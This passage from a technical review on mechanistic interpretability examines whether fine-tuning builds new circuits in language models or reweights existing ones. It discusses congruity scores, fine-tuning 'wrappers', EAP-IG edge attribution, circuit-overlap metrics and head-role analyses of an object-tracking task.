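Sun and Toneva tested real language models on the task with sentences like the one about Juana, Kristi and the mango. Earlier studies had found that OpenAI's GPT-2 models share one circuit for this task and that the Pythia models share a different one. They made ten variants of each model by patching the heads outside the known circuit with activations from a prompt in which the two names were swapped. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them. Two of the smaller Pythia models had unusually high congruity with a GPT-2 model, and it is unclear why.

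This is encouraging, but the models within each family also share training data and a tokenizer, so their activations may be similar for reasons unrelated to this task. In a third experiment, GPT-2's next-word prediction had a congruity of 0.48 with its labelling of parts of speech, higher than the 0.43 between two ways of sorting a list and checking it. A congruity score is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline from the same set-up.

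### What a base and a tuned model would need

Sun and Toneva did not compare a base model with its fine-tuned version, but the method seems well suited to it, since it does not require a finished circuit for either model. Someone who wanted to try would first need a task that both models perform, as with causal abstraction, and here a theorem shows what goes wrong otherwise. Sun and Toneva prove that if two interpretations differ by at most ε, then

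ε ≥ [d − (δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ)] / (L + 1)

Here d is the distance between the two models' activations and Δ is a limit on how much their outputs differ. The two δs measure how far activations and outputs are from being linear functions of each other, and L measures how strongly a small change in the circuit can affect the activations. If fine-tuning has changed the outputs a lot, Δ is large and the right-hand side can fall below zero, in which case the theorem rules out nothing.

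Next, the researcher would have to find unimportant components in both models. Patching components one at a time takes much less work than looking for a minimal circuit. Because of backup heads, though, it would be wise to check that each variant still does the task after all its alterations. The researcher should also compare the variants with each other, as in the steps above, and not the two original models. A lightly tuned model may be closer to its base than either is to its own altered variants. If so, comparing the original models would make both shares 0 and give two nearly identical models a congruity of 0.

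The choice of alterations also sets the level of detail of the comparison, which matters here as it did for the adder. Sun and Toneva give another reason to fix a level. Given any two models with the same outputs, a third network could run both side by side and average their answers, and each model would then correctly describe that network. If we alter only the heads outside the circuit, the heads inside it stay the same, so the comparison reflects some of their details as well as the algorithm. To compare algorithms alone, we would also need variants that carry out the same steps with different heads, and these are much harder to produce for a language model than for a hand-written program.

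The congruity score would also need a baseline, because fine-tuning shifts many activations unrelated to the task. One could train the base model a little further on its own pretraining data and measure how much the score drops. A drop after the real fine-tuning would count as evidence of a new algorithm only if it were clearly larger than this baseline drop.

### A wrapper around an old ability

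Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, did fine-tune networks whose original abilities they knew. Their result became an early reference point for the view that fine-tuning changes little underneath, and it already appears in an earlier version, *How does fine-tuning affect your model?*

The experiments used two kinds of transformer. One was compiled from a program that counts the letter a in a string. The other had about 3 million parameters and was trained on strings generated by a formal grammar, a set of rules for building sequences. It learned five kinds of task, including counting letters. Both were then fine-tuned to count b instead.

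In some of the fine-tuning data for the grammar model, every string contained exactly one more b than a. A network can get the right answer on such strings by learning to count b, or by the shortcut of counting a as before and adding one. In one run, the grammar model had rarely been trained to count b in pretraining, and all the fine-tuning strings allowed the shortcut. After 10,000 steps, the model was right on 100% of new strings that allowed the shortcut and 0% of those that did not. On strings without the shortcut, its accuracy at its old task of counting a had dropped from 100% to 17.5%. Someone who saw only its answers might have concluded that fine-tuning had destroyed the old ability and replaced it with a poor new one.

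Jain and colleagues propose that the old ability is intact and that fine-tuning has added a small transformation, which they call a wrapper. If f is the old ability and g the wrapper, the tuned network computes

output = g(f(x))

Here f(x) is the number of a's, and g adds 1. Given four a's and either five or nine b's, the network computes 4 and returns 5, which is correct for five b's but wrong for nine. If we could delete g, it would return 4 in both cases, as it did before fine-tuning.

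To find the wrapper, the researchers calculated which neurons to remove to reduce the error on the old task, and set those neurons to zero. After fine-tuning with a small learning rate (the size of each training step), removing between 5 and 15 neurons was enough to restore the ability to count the letter a, and performance on the new task fell at the same time. In the compiled transformer, removing one weight raised accuracy on the old task by over 60%. The pruned network still gave a variety of answers, so it was not just repeating a common one. Pruning seems to have uncovered the ability rather than created it, even though the choice of neurons relied on data from the old task, because it is hard to see how deleting a dozen neurons could build a letter counter from nothing.

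They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the activations, on each layer. In most settings, the probes predicted the number of a's about as well after fine-tuning as before. A probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it, so the pruning is better evidence for an intact mechanism.

Jain and colleagues also retrained the tuned models on the old task. Models pretrained heavily on both letters recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, while those with a wrapper took about 3,000. A comparison model that had never learned to count the letter a needed 4,500 steps and a larger learning rate. The saving was therefore fairly modest for the models with a wrapper, which matter most here. Recovery was similarly quick in models deliberately trained to give wrong answers to the old task.

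In a further experiment, any of several markers at the start of the string could specify the same count. Fine-tuning with one marker made the model fail to count a's when the string began with that marker. If pretraining had included enough examples of counting b's, the model still counted a's perfectly when the string began with a different marker.

The next experiment used several methods to train a language model with 91 million parameters, which writes children's stories, to stop writing plot twists. One method left twists in 12% of its stories, the same share as in a control model that had never seen any in pretraining. Both models were then trained on stories with twists. After 30 steps, the first model wrote twists in 44% or 56% of its stories, depending on the learning rate used to suppress them, against 31% for the control. After 300 steps, it did so in 81% or 69%, against 44%. This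 is the fairest comparison because the other methods had not fully suppressed twists, and it supports the idea that the model had kept the ability to write them.

There are exceptions. With the largest learning rate, the compiled transformer learned to count b, and retraining with a small learning rate did not bring the old ability back. Another compiled program sorted letters and then read off the fifth largest. When the network learned to read a different position, the sorting stayed intact only at the smallest learning rate, and higher rates distorted it. In one setting without the shortcut, the grammar model could hardly count b at first, but fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 27% to 100%. Jain and colleagues accept that it acquired this ability during fine-tuning.

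### Is the wrapper new?

Under the component criterion, the wrapper is a new part if the components are single neurons, because a handful of neurons now perform a step that the old circuit lacked. If the components are whole heads and MLP layers, those neurons may well sit in layers that the old circuit already used. The old and new circuits could then have the same components, and the comparison would miss the wrapper.

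By the feature criterion, the change is a reweighting of an existing mechanism, because the base model already represented the number of a's and fine-tuning changed only how that number affects the answer. This holds even though we can identify the neurons responsible and delete them.

The algorithm criterion can go either way. "Count a" and "count a, then add one" are different procedures, and the second has an extra step. But we can also describe both models with the formula

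output = number of a's + q

where q is 0 before fine-tuning and 1 afterwards. Now the algorithm is the same and only a setting has changed. This is a fairer use of an adjustable setting than the weighted sum in the two-detector network, because q can't turn a counter of a into a counter of b. A model that had really learned to count b would not fit the formula.

### From small networks to language models

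Experiments on small networks can show that something is possible. One network had 85 circuits that scored perfectly, so a perfect score does not guarantee a unique circuit. Finding even one wrapper proves that an ability can survive when a model's answers suggest it is gone. Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models may not have the same problem, but argue that anyone who believes this has to show why it would disappear. That seems right, at least for tests that people already use on large models without knowing the true answer.

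These experiments are much less informative about how often such things happen. Jain and colleagues built a shortcut into their data and mostly used small learning rates, and both choices make a wrapper more likely. They say that synthetic tasks are meant to develop hypotheses, not necessarily to explain the success of large language models. Their grammar model also received a marker for each task, which kept the tasks separate. In a language model, many abilities are active on the same prompt and use the same features, so changing one may do more damage to others.

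It isn't clear whether scale would increase or decrease the number of explanations. In the XOR experiments, wider networks had far more explanations, while networks with several tasks had fewer. A language model is much wider than these networks and has many more tasks, and no one can extrapolate both trends from networks with at most five neurons per layer and six tasks.

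## Comparing which heads and connections are used

Researchers can check every possible circuit in the XOR network, but a language model has too many. GPT-2 small, a common test model, has 32,491 edges, so the number of possible subsets of edges has nearly ten thousand digits. To apply the component criterion to a language model, researchers therefore score each edge by how much it matters to the task, keep the highest-scoring edges, and compare the resulting circuits in the base and tuned models.

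### Scoring every edge

Patching gives exact scores but takes a separate run of the model for each edge. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, introduced a much faster method that most of the studies below use: edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG. It needs pairs of prompts such as "The keys on the cabinet" (clean), which calls for "are", and "The key on the cabinet" (corrupted), which calls for "is". For an edge from component u to component v,

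score(u → v) = (z′ − z) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₘ) / m

Here z is u's output on the clean prompt and z′ is its output on the corrupted one. Each g is a gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes as the input to v changes. The loss is a number that is low when the model does the task well. The method computes these gradients on m blends of the two prompts, from mostly corrupted to fully clean, and Hanna and colleagues used five. The score is the change in u's output multiplied by the average gradient.

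An earlier method, plain edge attribution patching, used only the gradient on the clean prompt. Suppose an activation z is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the loss is 1 − z when z is below 1 and 0 otherwise. Patching raises the loss from 0 to 1, but the earlier method gives the edge a score of 0 because the loss is flat around z = 2. If z changes in proportion to the blend, five blends put it at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is −1 at the first two points and 0 at the others, so its average is −0.4 and the score is (0 − 2) × (−0.4) = 0.8, which is much closer to the true effect of 1.

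On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's scores correlated with the exact scores at above 0.8. Its ranking of the edges was less reliable. It matched the exact ranking better than the earlier method did only among roughly the top 50 edges, and it did worse over all edges. A circuit with 5% of GPT-2 small's edges has about 1,600 edges, so most of them rank below the top 50, where EAP-IG is weakest.

### What an overlap number means

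If both circuits have the same number of edges, each added edge must replace another. Replacing 10 of 100 edges leaves 90 shared edges and 110 that appear in at least one circuit, so the overlap is 90/110, or about 0.82.

| Edges replaced, out of 100 | Shared | In either circuit | Overlap (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 105 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 90 | 110 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 75 | 125 | 0.60 |
| 35 | 65 | 135 | 0.48 |
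| 50 | 50 | 150 | 0.33 |

Two random selections of 5% of the edges would have an overlap of about 0.03, so even 0.33 is far above chance.

The overlap depends only on whether each edge passes the threshold. An edge can enter the circuit because its score rose by 1%, while another can lose 90% of its score and stay in. Researchers usually rank edges by the absolute value of their scores, since an edge that makes the model worse at the task is still part of the mechanism. An edge that used to help and now hurts can therefore count as unchanged.

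### Arithmetic before and after fine-tuning

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, used this procedure to argue that fine-tuning creates new circuits. Earlier studies, including the one about objects in boxes, had mostly looked at tasks that the base model could already do. Wang and colleagues chose five kinds of arithmetic problems that their base models did badly on. Their main experiments trained the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model with LoRA, which trains small extra matrices.

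| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 300 | 18.3% | 80.5% |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8% | 96.3% |
| Continuing a number sequence | 15.7% | 92.7% |
| Least common multiple | 18.8% | 92.8% |
| Values of a linear function | 32.0% | 98.6% |

They set aside a fifth of the problems for finding and testing circuits, then extracted a circuit from the base model and from each of ten checkpoints during fine-tuning. Each circuit kept the top 5% of edges. Faithfulness was above 80% on most tasks both before and during fine-tuning. The exception was addition and subtraction, where it was 77.5% in the base model.

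To measure change, they counted how many components or edges changed from one checkpoint to the next:

change rate = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / (n × S₀) × 100%

Here cₜ is the number of changes in step t, and S₀ is the number of components or edges in the initial circuit. Edges changed at two to three times the rate of components. Changes became rarer as training went on and were concentrated in the middle layers, while the earliest layers hardly changed. Edges also changed more than components in two larger models (GPT-Neo 2.7B and OPT 6.7B), with two other methods that train few parameters, and when all the weights were trained. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly keeps the components and rearranges the edges between them into a new circuit.

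Edges would probably change more than components whatever training did, because a component stays in the circuit as long as it keeps at least one edge. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLP layers, so a circuit with 5% of its edges has about ten edges per component. If a component has five edges, and each independently has a 20% chance of dropping out, the chance of losing all five is about 0.03%. The change rate also sums the changes at every step, so an edge that leaves and later returns counts twice, even though it is in both the first circuit and the last.

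The edge changes do carry some information. Wang and colleagues gave larger LoRA matrices to the five layers whose edges had changed most. Accuracy on number sequences was 92.2%, against 81.7% with five randomly chosen layers. The gains on the other tasks in the table were between 0.5 and 5.2 percentage points. This is evidence about which layers matter for fine-tuning, but it leaves open whether the result is a new circuit or a reweighted old one.

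Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, found a similar pattern but drew the opposite conclusion. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on prompts that contradict well-known facts, such as a claim that Lionel Messi plays basketball. When the claim was a single sentence, the base models went along with it 65–87% of the time and the tuned models 22–37%. The overlap between the most important heads before and after tuning was 0.60 to 0.82, and the overlap between the top 50 edges was 0.39 to 0.61.

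Pandere and colleagues decided in advance to count an overlap above 0.6 as high and one below 0.3 as low, and to judge whether a circuit was new by its heads alone. By that rule, all three models kept their old circuit. In the Qwen model, 22 of the top 50 edges had changed, fewer than the 27 needed to count as rewired. Setting the cut-offs beforehand is good practice, but they are still arbitrary. Wang and colleagues also report high similarity between components, so under this rule they would probably have reported an old circuit too. The disagreement is largely about whether to judge a circuit by its heads or its edges.

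### How much would change anyway

As with the XOR network, the comparison needs a baseline from an unchanged model. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that a circuit is an estimate from a sample of prompts. Even when they patched edges exactly, the scores varied a lot between prompts for the same task. Applying a threshold can turn small errors in the average scores into large differences between circuits. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes the same problem with EAP-IG, whose circuits change when researchers draw new prompts from the same distribution, and proposes a variant that is at least as stable. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports that plain edge attribution patching gives different circuits when only the names change in sentences like the one about Juana, Kristi and the mango.

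In a related test, Wang and colleagues altered between 10% and 90% of the problems, for example by turning 7 + 12 into 7 + 15, and measured how much the new circuit overlapped with the original. The overlap was much higher in the base and tuned models than in a network with random weights, so the circuits reflect something the models have learned. But resampling noise could still explain why the base and tuned circuits differ. To rule that out, Wang and colleagues would have had to compare the overlap between circuits found in one model on two samples of problems with the overlap between the base and tuned models' circuits.

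Because the problems were the same at every checkpoint, and EAP-IG gives the same circuit whenever the weights and prompts are the same, the observed changes in the circuit must come from training. A different sample of problems might still have shown different edges changing, or fewer of them.

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned models on anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. The two kinds of model shared 64–66% of their top 5% of edges (an IoU of about 0.48). Within a single model, the circuits for low and high anchors shared only 66–71%. Instruction tuning therefore changed the circuit only slightly more than switching between low and high anchors did, so the overlap between models doesn't by itself show that much of the circuit is new.

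Another possible baseline is a second run of the same fine-tuning recipe, which *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) uses for differences in activations. This is the right baseline for claims about what a recipe does in general, but it is less suitable for claims about a particular model. Two runs could each produce a new circuit in a different place, and the difference between the runs would then be large even though both circuits were new.

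### A circuit for a task the model fails

Using hard tasks makes Wang and colleagues' study more realistic, but it makes the comparison harder to interpret. Faithfulness compares a circuit with the model it came from, even if that model performs badly. Before fine-tuning, Pythia got about 82% of additions and subtractions up to 300 wrong, so a faithful circuit for the base model mostly shows how it reaches wrong answers, while the tuned model's circuit mostly shows how it reaches right ones. The circuits may differ simply because they produce different behaviours.

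Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, argue that a model that has never learned a task has no mechanism for it, so looking for one gives misleading results. To decide which parts of a model to train, they tried to predict which parts would matter after fine-tuning by training the model very lightly on 1% of the data and extrapolating. Choosing parts this way gave better training results than choosing the parts that mattered in the lightly trained model, and the advantage grew with the difficulty of the task. This suggests that the important parts shift further when the model has more to learn, although better training results are only indirect evidence about mechanisms.

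A fairer comparison might use only problems that the base model already solves. Before fine-tuning, Pythia solved 46.9% of additions and subtractions up to 100, so about 470 of the 1,000 problems set aside for circuit analysis should be usable. If the circuit for those problems also changed a lot, new behaviour could not fully explain the change.

### Running a circuit on another task

Overlap treats all edges alike, although some matter far more than others. In 2024, Hanna and colleagues tested whether overlap predicts that the circuit for one task will also work on another. They ran circuits for nine simple tasks in GPT-2 small on all the other tasks. Most of these circuits were at least 85% faithful on their own task.

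Overlap and faithfulness across tasks were closely correlated, at 0.86 for component overlap and 0.83 for edge overlap. Circuits that shared almost nothing rarely worked on each other's tasks, but moderate overlap predicted little. The circuits for naming a capital city's country and for naming a thing's category, such as gems for diamonds, had a component overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on categories. The circuits for two other tasks, both about choosing a larger number, had a similar overlap of 0.64, and each worked well on the other's task.

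That difference probably arises because the category circuit is much larger. IoU can't reflect it, because IoU is the same in both directions. IoU also ignores which parts are missing. In the two-name task, one automatically found circuit included at least 90% of the components that researchers had identified by hand, yet its faithfulness was 0%. Hanna and colleagues therefore recommend measuring faithfulness separately. For a base and a tuned model, that means running the old circuit inside the tuned network, as in the two-detector example.

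Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, made the same two measurements on ten language and arithmetic tasks in five newer models. Edge overlap was generally low, though higher between sums written in digits and sums written in words. Faithfulness separated the tasks more clearly, with arithmetic circuits doing poorly on grammar and grammar circuits doing poorly on arithmetic.

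There was an exception in Llama 3.1 8B, where the circuit for writing an expression out in words could also calculate reasonably well. The effect was weaker when each circuit had only as many edges as it needed to reach 85% faithfulness, so surplus edges probably explain part of it. Kisako and colleagues also suspect that a few edges account for much of the performance on several tasks. If so, two circuits can have low overlap and still depend on the same essential edges.

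A high overlap can be just as uninformative. Li and Subramani used EAP-IG to find circuits of heads and MLP layers for six tasks in five models. Circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, largely because they contained the same MLP layers. Disabling another task's circuit hurt performance on a task nearly as much as disabling its own. When they used EAP-IG and a second scoring method on the same task, the resulting circuits had an overlap of only 0.23. An overlap of 0.6 between a base and a tuned model would therefore barely exceed the overlap between different tasks in one model, at least for circuits that include MLP layers.

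### Two circuits in the same GPT-2

Even a very low overlap doesn't show that training has changed anything. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes two circuits in the same GPT-2 small model, with the same weights, that both choose the right name every time in the task with the two names. The circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share 96, or 4.1% of the 2,351 edges that appear in either. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46 edges. The paper reports similar pairs for eight other benchmarks, with overlaps between 5.1% and 11.0%.

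To find these circuits, the researchers trained a switch on every edge. The training favored circuits that gave right answers, used few edges, and left the rest of the model performing poorly without them. When looking for the second circuit, the researchers added a penalty for reusing edges from the first. An edge whose switch is off carries zeros, so each circuit has to work without help from the rest of the model.

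Training the switches is still training, and with tens of thousands of them to set, the search might assemble a circuit that does the task in a way the full model never does. The smallest circuit in the paper makes this quite plausible. It has three edges, which run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the values of one late attention head, and from that head to the output. It chooses the right name 86.7% of the time. But nothing feeds the head's queries and keys, so it can't select a word to attend to and presumably averages over all of them. This may be enough to distinguish a name that occurs twice from one that occurs once, but in the full model the head does receive queries and keys. However, removing all three edges from the full model lowers its accuracy to 31%, so they do matter there.

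With both large circuits removed, the rest of the network is about 46% accurate, slightly worse than guessing. The search was designed to produce this result, so it is not good evidence that the full model relies on both circuits.

The objection is weaker against ACDC's results, because ACDC trains nothing. It gave different circuits when the researchers changed only the order in which it visited the heads within a layer. With patched activations instead of zeros, these circuits had 353 edges on average, and 174 edges appeared in all of them. Another method trains switches, but without a penalty for overlap. Its lowest overlap between two runs was 0.06 when the circuit only had to give the right answer, and 0.34 when it had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next word. So a method can find different circuits without trained switches, but overlaps of a few per cent seem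 to need both trained switches and a test that checks only the answer.

EAP-IG always returns the same circuit for the same weights and prompts, so it can hide alternative circuits that work about equally well. Suppose a base model has two such circuits, and fine-tuning slightly strengthens the one with lower scores. That circuit could then rank first, and it would look new in a comparison of the top edges even though the base model already had it.

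### Training that shrinks a circuit

Fine-tuning can also make a circuit much smaller while leaving it in the same place. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) does this by alternating between pruning and training. Each round removes up to 30% of the remaining edges, then trains a LoRA adapter so that the model reproduces its original output through the edges that are left. The method undoes the round if accuracy falls by more than 5 percentage points or if perplexity on ordinary text rises by more than 5%.

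Across four tasks and eight models, the final circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than the circuits EAP-IG found in the original models, and were smaller in 30 of 32 cases. The same pruning procedure without training produced circuits on average 7.4 times larger than the trained ones. The reduction therefore comes mostly from changing the weights rather than from a better search.

In the median case, all the tuned circuit's surviving edges already belonged to the original model's EAP-IG circuit. But a circuit that lies entirely inside one 8.1 times its size has an intersection over union (IoU) of only 1/8.1, or about 0.12, which makes it look almost completely new. The share of the tuned circuit's edges that the original circuit already contained, here 100%, would be more informative. Even that doesn't prove that the edges still do the same thing, as Senthil Kumar acknowledges, because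 the weights have changed.

Ordinary fine-tuning had a weaker effect of the same kind. After standard LoRA training, EAP-IG found circuits about half as large as those in the original models. Always keeping the top 5% of edges hides this difference because it makes both circuits the same size. If the tuned model needs only half of those edges, the rest hardly matter, and tiny differences in score determine which ones are included. This could explain some of the edge changes that Wang and colleagues report. To test this, one could find the smallest circuit in each model that reaches a fixed level of faithfulness, then count the edges in the tuned circuit that are missing from the base circuit.

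## Comparing what the heads do

In their study of how models track objects in boxes, Prakash and colleagues compared the heads' roles as well as which heads took part. Their argument that fine-tuning enhances existing mechanisms has to depend mostly on the roles, because the circuits differ more than that conclusion suggests.

### Which object is in the box

The task is to complete texts such as "The key is in Box M, the lamp is in Box T, … Box M contains the". There are always seven boxes, so picking one of the objects at random would be right 14% of the time. The object comes before the box in the description but after it in the sentence to be completed, so the model can't find an earlier copy of that sentence and continue it.

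The base model, Llama-7B, gets 66% right on the box task. Vicuna, fine-tuned on conversations, gets 67%. Goat, fine-tuned on arithmetic with LoRA, gets 82%, and so does FLoat, for which Prakash and colleagues trained all the weights on the same arithmetic. They wanted to know why fine-tuning on arithmetic improves accuracy on this task.

They looked for the base circuit with path patching, a form of edge patching. Working backwards from the output, they found four groups of heads. In the order in which information passes through them:

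- Group D works at the first mention of the box's letter and collects information about that part of the description.
- Group C works at the letter in the question and picks up this information from the first mention.
- Group B works at the last token and copies the information from the letter in the question.
- Group A also works at the last token. It uses what group B supplies to find the right object and raises that object's score.

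Prakash and colleagues first kept 90 heads, then dropped those that contributed less than 1%, which left 72. They kept every MLP layer, so the circuit describes only how information moves between tokens. On its own, the circuit gets 66% right, the same as the full model. They then ran the same 72 heads in the tuned models.

| Model | Full model | Base circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
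| Llama-7B (base) | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size scored 0% or 1%, so the old circuit still works. But the full Goat model is 16 points better than the base model, while the old circuit is only 7 points better inside Goat and 6 points better inside FLoat. More than half of the improvement disappears when the other heads are disabled, although faithfulness is close to 0.9.

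### Three tests for what a head carries

Prakash and colleagues assigned roles to the heads using desiderata-based component masking, which Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*. A desideratum is a prediction of what patching should do if a set of heads carries a certain kind of information. Suppose that in the original prompt a key is in Box M, a lamp is in Box T and a coin is in Box R, and the question is about Box M. In the alternate prompt, from which we copy activations, a fork is in Box A, a drum is in Box B and a sock is in Box C.

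| If the heads carry | and the alternate prompt asks about | the answer should change from "key" to |
|---|---|---|
| the object itself | Box B | drum |
| the box's letter | Box T | lamp |
| the object's position | Box C | coin, the third object in the original |

For each test, the method learns which heads to patch. Every head gets a weight w between 0 and 1, and its output becomes

w × (original output) + (1 − w) × (alternate output)

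Training adjusts the weights to raise the score of the predicted answer, with a penalty for each head it patches. At the end, every weight is rounded to 0 or 1.

The method's results depend heavily on the tests. Davies and colleagues looked for the parts of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model that look up a variable's value in simple sums. When they required only that patching in a different value change the answer accordingly, training selected ten MLP layers, mostly late ones, which probably write out the finished result. When they also required that switching between plus and minus have no effect, training selected nine heads, mostly in the middle layers, and one MLP layer.

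In the base circuit for the box task, all 40 heads in group A carried the object, while 5 of the 7 heads in group B and 14 of the 20 in group C carried its position. Group D responded to none of the tests. Prakash and colleagues call the groups value fetchers (A), position transmitters (B), position detectors (C) and structure readers (D), but they based the last name only on where those heads attend. When they patched the same heads in the tuned models, groups A, B and C kept their roles, and group A carried the object more reliably than in the base model. On this evidence, the mechanism is old by the algorithm criterion.

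### The circuits with 175 heads

By contrast, searching Goat and FLoat from scratch produced a circuit of 175 heads for each model. Prakash and colleagues describe both circuits as roughly containing the base circuit. If each contained all 72 of the base circuit's heads, the overlap would be 72/175, or about 0.41. The overlap calculated from the lists of heads in the paper's appendices is lower.

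| Group | Base circuit | Goat circuit | In both | Role found, base | Role found, Goat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 68 | 27 | 40 | 56 |
| B | 7 | 28 | 6 | 5 | 15 |
| C | 20 | 40 | 16 | 14 | 18 |
| D | 5 | 39 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 72 | 175 | 54 | 59 | 89 |

FLoat's circuit also shares 54 heads with the base circuit. Each new circuit therefore lacks a quarter of the base circuit's heads, and the overlap is 54/193, or 0.28.

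These totals count a head once for each token position where it works. The 72 entries in the base circuit involve 67 different heads, and Goat's 175 involve 151. Five of the base model's value fetchers also appear in Goat's group B. Both groups work at the last token, so these five can be counted as shared, which raises the overlap to 0.31. Their function may have changed, or they may always have had both functions, since the search groups heads by what they affect and one head can affect several things.

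The circuits differ in size partly because the searches started from different numbers of heads. Prakash and colleagues started from 90 heads for the base model and 200 for the tuned models, so the base circuit could never have reached 175 heads. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) also fixes sizes in advance, setting its five groups at 50, 50, 25, 10 and 10 heads before pruning. A fair comparison of sizes would start both searches from the same number of heads.

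There is also good evidence that the added heads were already active before fine-tuning. When Prakash and colleagues ran Goat's circuit in the base model, it got 77% right, compared with 66% for the full base model. Disabling the heads outside Goat's circuit therefore closes 11 of the 16 points between the base model and Goat without any training. Prakash and colleagues suspect that some of the disabled heads had been pushing the model away from the right answer. FLoat's circuit had a smaller effect, reaching 69%. Both results suggest that fine-tuning worked partly by reweighting, shifting the balance between heads that could already help and heads that interfered.

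The evidence is thinner for Prakash and colleagues' claim that the added heads do exactly what the old ones do. With three tests, they found a role for 82% of the base circuit but only 51% of Goat's and 54% of FLoat's. Because the method penalises every head it patches, it may leave out heads that do the same job but add little. It would also leave out heads that do something none of the tests can detect.

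### Where the improvement comes from

To locate the improvement, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching, which copies activations from the tuned model into the base model on the same prompt. Copying the outputs of Goat's or FLoat's value fetchers raised the base model's accuracy to that of the tuned model. Copying the position transmitters' outputs also helped substantially, but not as much.

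The base model can use the outputs of the fine-tuned heads, even though fine-tuning could have changed how the heads encode objects and positions too much for that. This compatibility counts towards "old" by the feature criterion, but only indirectly, because the experiment doesn't identify any features.

This doesn't show that the value fetchers themselves improved. Asiaee (2026) explains in *Specialist Mediators* that a patch on a late component overwrites whatever earlier components send through it. Suppose component u feeds component v, v passes what it receives to the output unchanged, and fine-tuning raises u by 1. Patching either one raises the output by 1. Adding the two effects would count the same improvement twice, and v would get full credit although its own computation hasn't changed.

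The value fetchers are in v's position. Their activations in Goat already reflect any better information from the earlier groups, so patching them could recover the whole gain even if all the improvement happened upstream. Since patching the position transmitters recovers only part of the gain, some of the improvement probably reaches the value fetchers by another route or arises in them. Asiaee also notes that more than one set of components may carry the same gain.

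### Heads that duplicate other heads

In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) followed a circuit through much longer training. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 6,360 sentences like the one about Juana, Kristi and the mango. In the original circuit, name-mover heads copy the right name to the output, and other heads make them less likely to copy the name that occurs twice. Before fine-tuning, the right name's logit exceeded the wrong one's by 3.55 on average.

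Three changes increased this margin. The original heads performed their functions more strongly, for example by attending less to the repeated name. New heads joined the circuit and performed the same functions. A backup head, which had copied names mainly when the regular name movers were disabled, became a regular name mover. Some heads in the circuit lower the correct name's score, and even these became stronger.

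| Passes through the data | Full model's margin | Added heads' contribution | Circuit size (share of model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 1.20 | 1.92% |
| 3 | 11.56 | 2.20 | 1.95% |
| 10 | 15.51 | 1.48 | 1.98% |
| 25 | 19.47 | 0.37 | 2.25% |
| 100 | 26.83 | 0.41 | 2.68% |

The added heads account for about 19% of the circuit's margin after three passes and less than 2% after a hundred, although the circuit keeps growing. Comparing components would therefore show more and more change even though the original heads account for nearly all of the margin. These figures may understate what the added heads contribute, because Chhabra and colleagues measured it by running the original circuit without them, and backup heads may have compensated for their absence.

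A duplicate counts as a new circuit under the component criterion but not under the algorithm criterion. The algorithm criterion seems better for explaining the model's output, but duplicates matter a great deal for switching the mechanism off. Removing the 40 value fetchers from the base Llama model cut its accuracy on the box task from 66% to 19%. Removing all 68 from Goat's circuit cut Goat's accuracy only from 82% to 41%, and FLoat still scored 51% after its 68 were removed. Prakash and colleagues suggest that other heads were also fetching the object, or that backup heads took over. Disabling only the heads on the base model's list could easily leave much of the mechanism running in Goat or FLoat.

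First, though, we need evidence that a head is a duplicate. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) propose swapping the weights of two heads and measuring how much the model's predictions change. If the heads do the same job, the change should be small. The results are summarised in a score from −1 to 1, which is higher when heads are more interchangeable with members of their own group than with other heads. The four groups in base Llama scored 0.17, and random groups scored −0.24. Heads in base Llama are therefore more interchangeable within their groups than across them, but only modestly. Running the same test on the heads added in Goat would show whether they can replace the old ones.

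*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found something similar without fine-tuning. Circuits for copying sequences of common tokens and sequences of rare tokens had different edges, but the edges specific to one frequency range were 81–97% as effective in the other ranges. The paper calls this "phantom specialization", a difference in structure with no matching difference in function.

Added heads are not always duplicates. Wang and colleagues argued for new circuits in their arithmetic study on the basis of edges, and *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports that post-training on mathematics produced "reasoning heads" that hardly mattered in the base model but became critical afterwards. The importance of these heads alone doesn't show whether they do a new job or do an old one more strongly.

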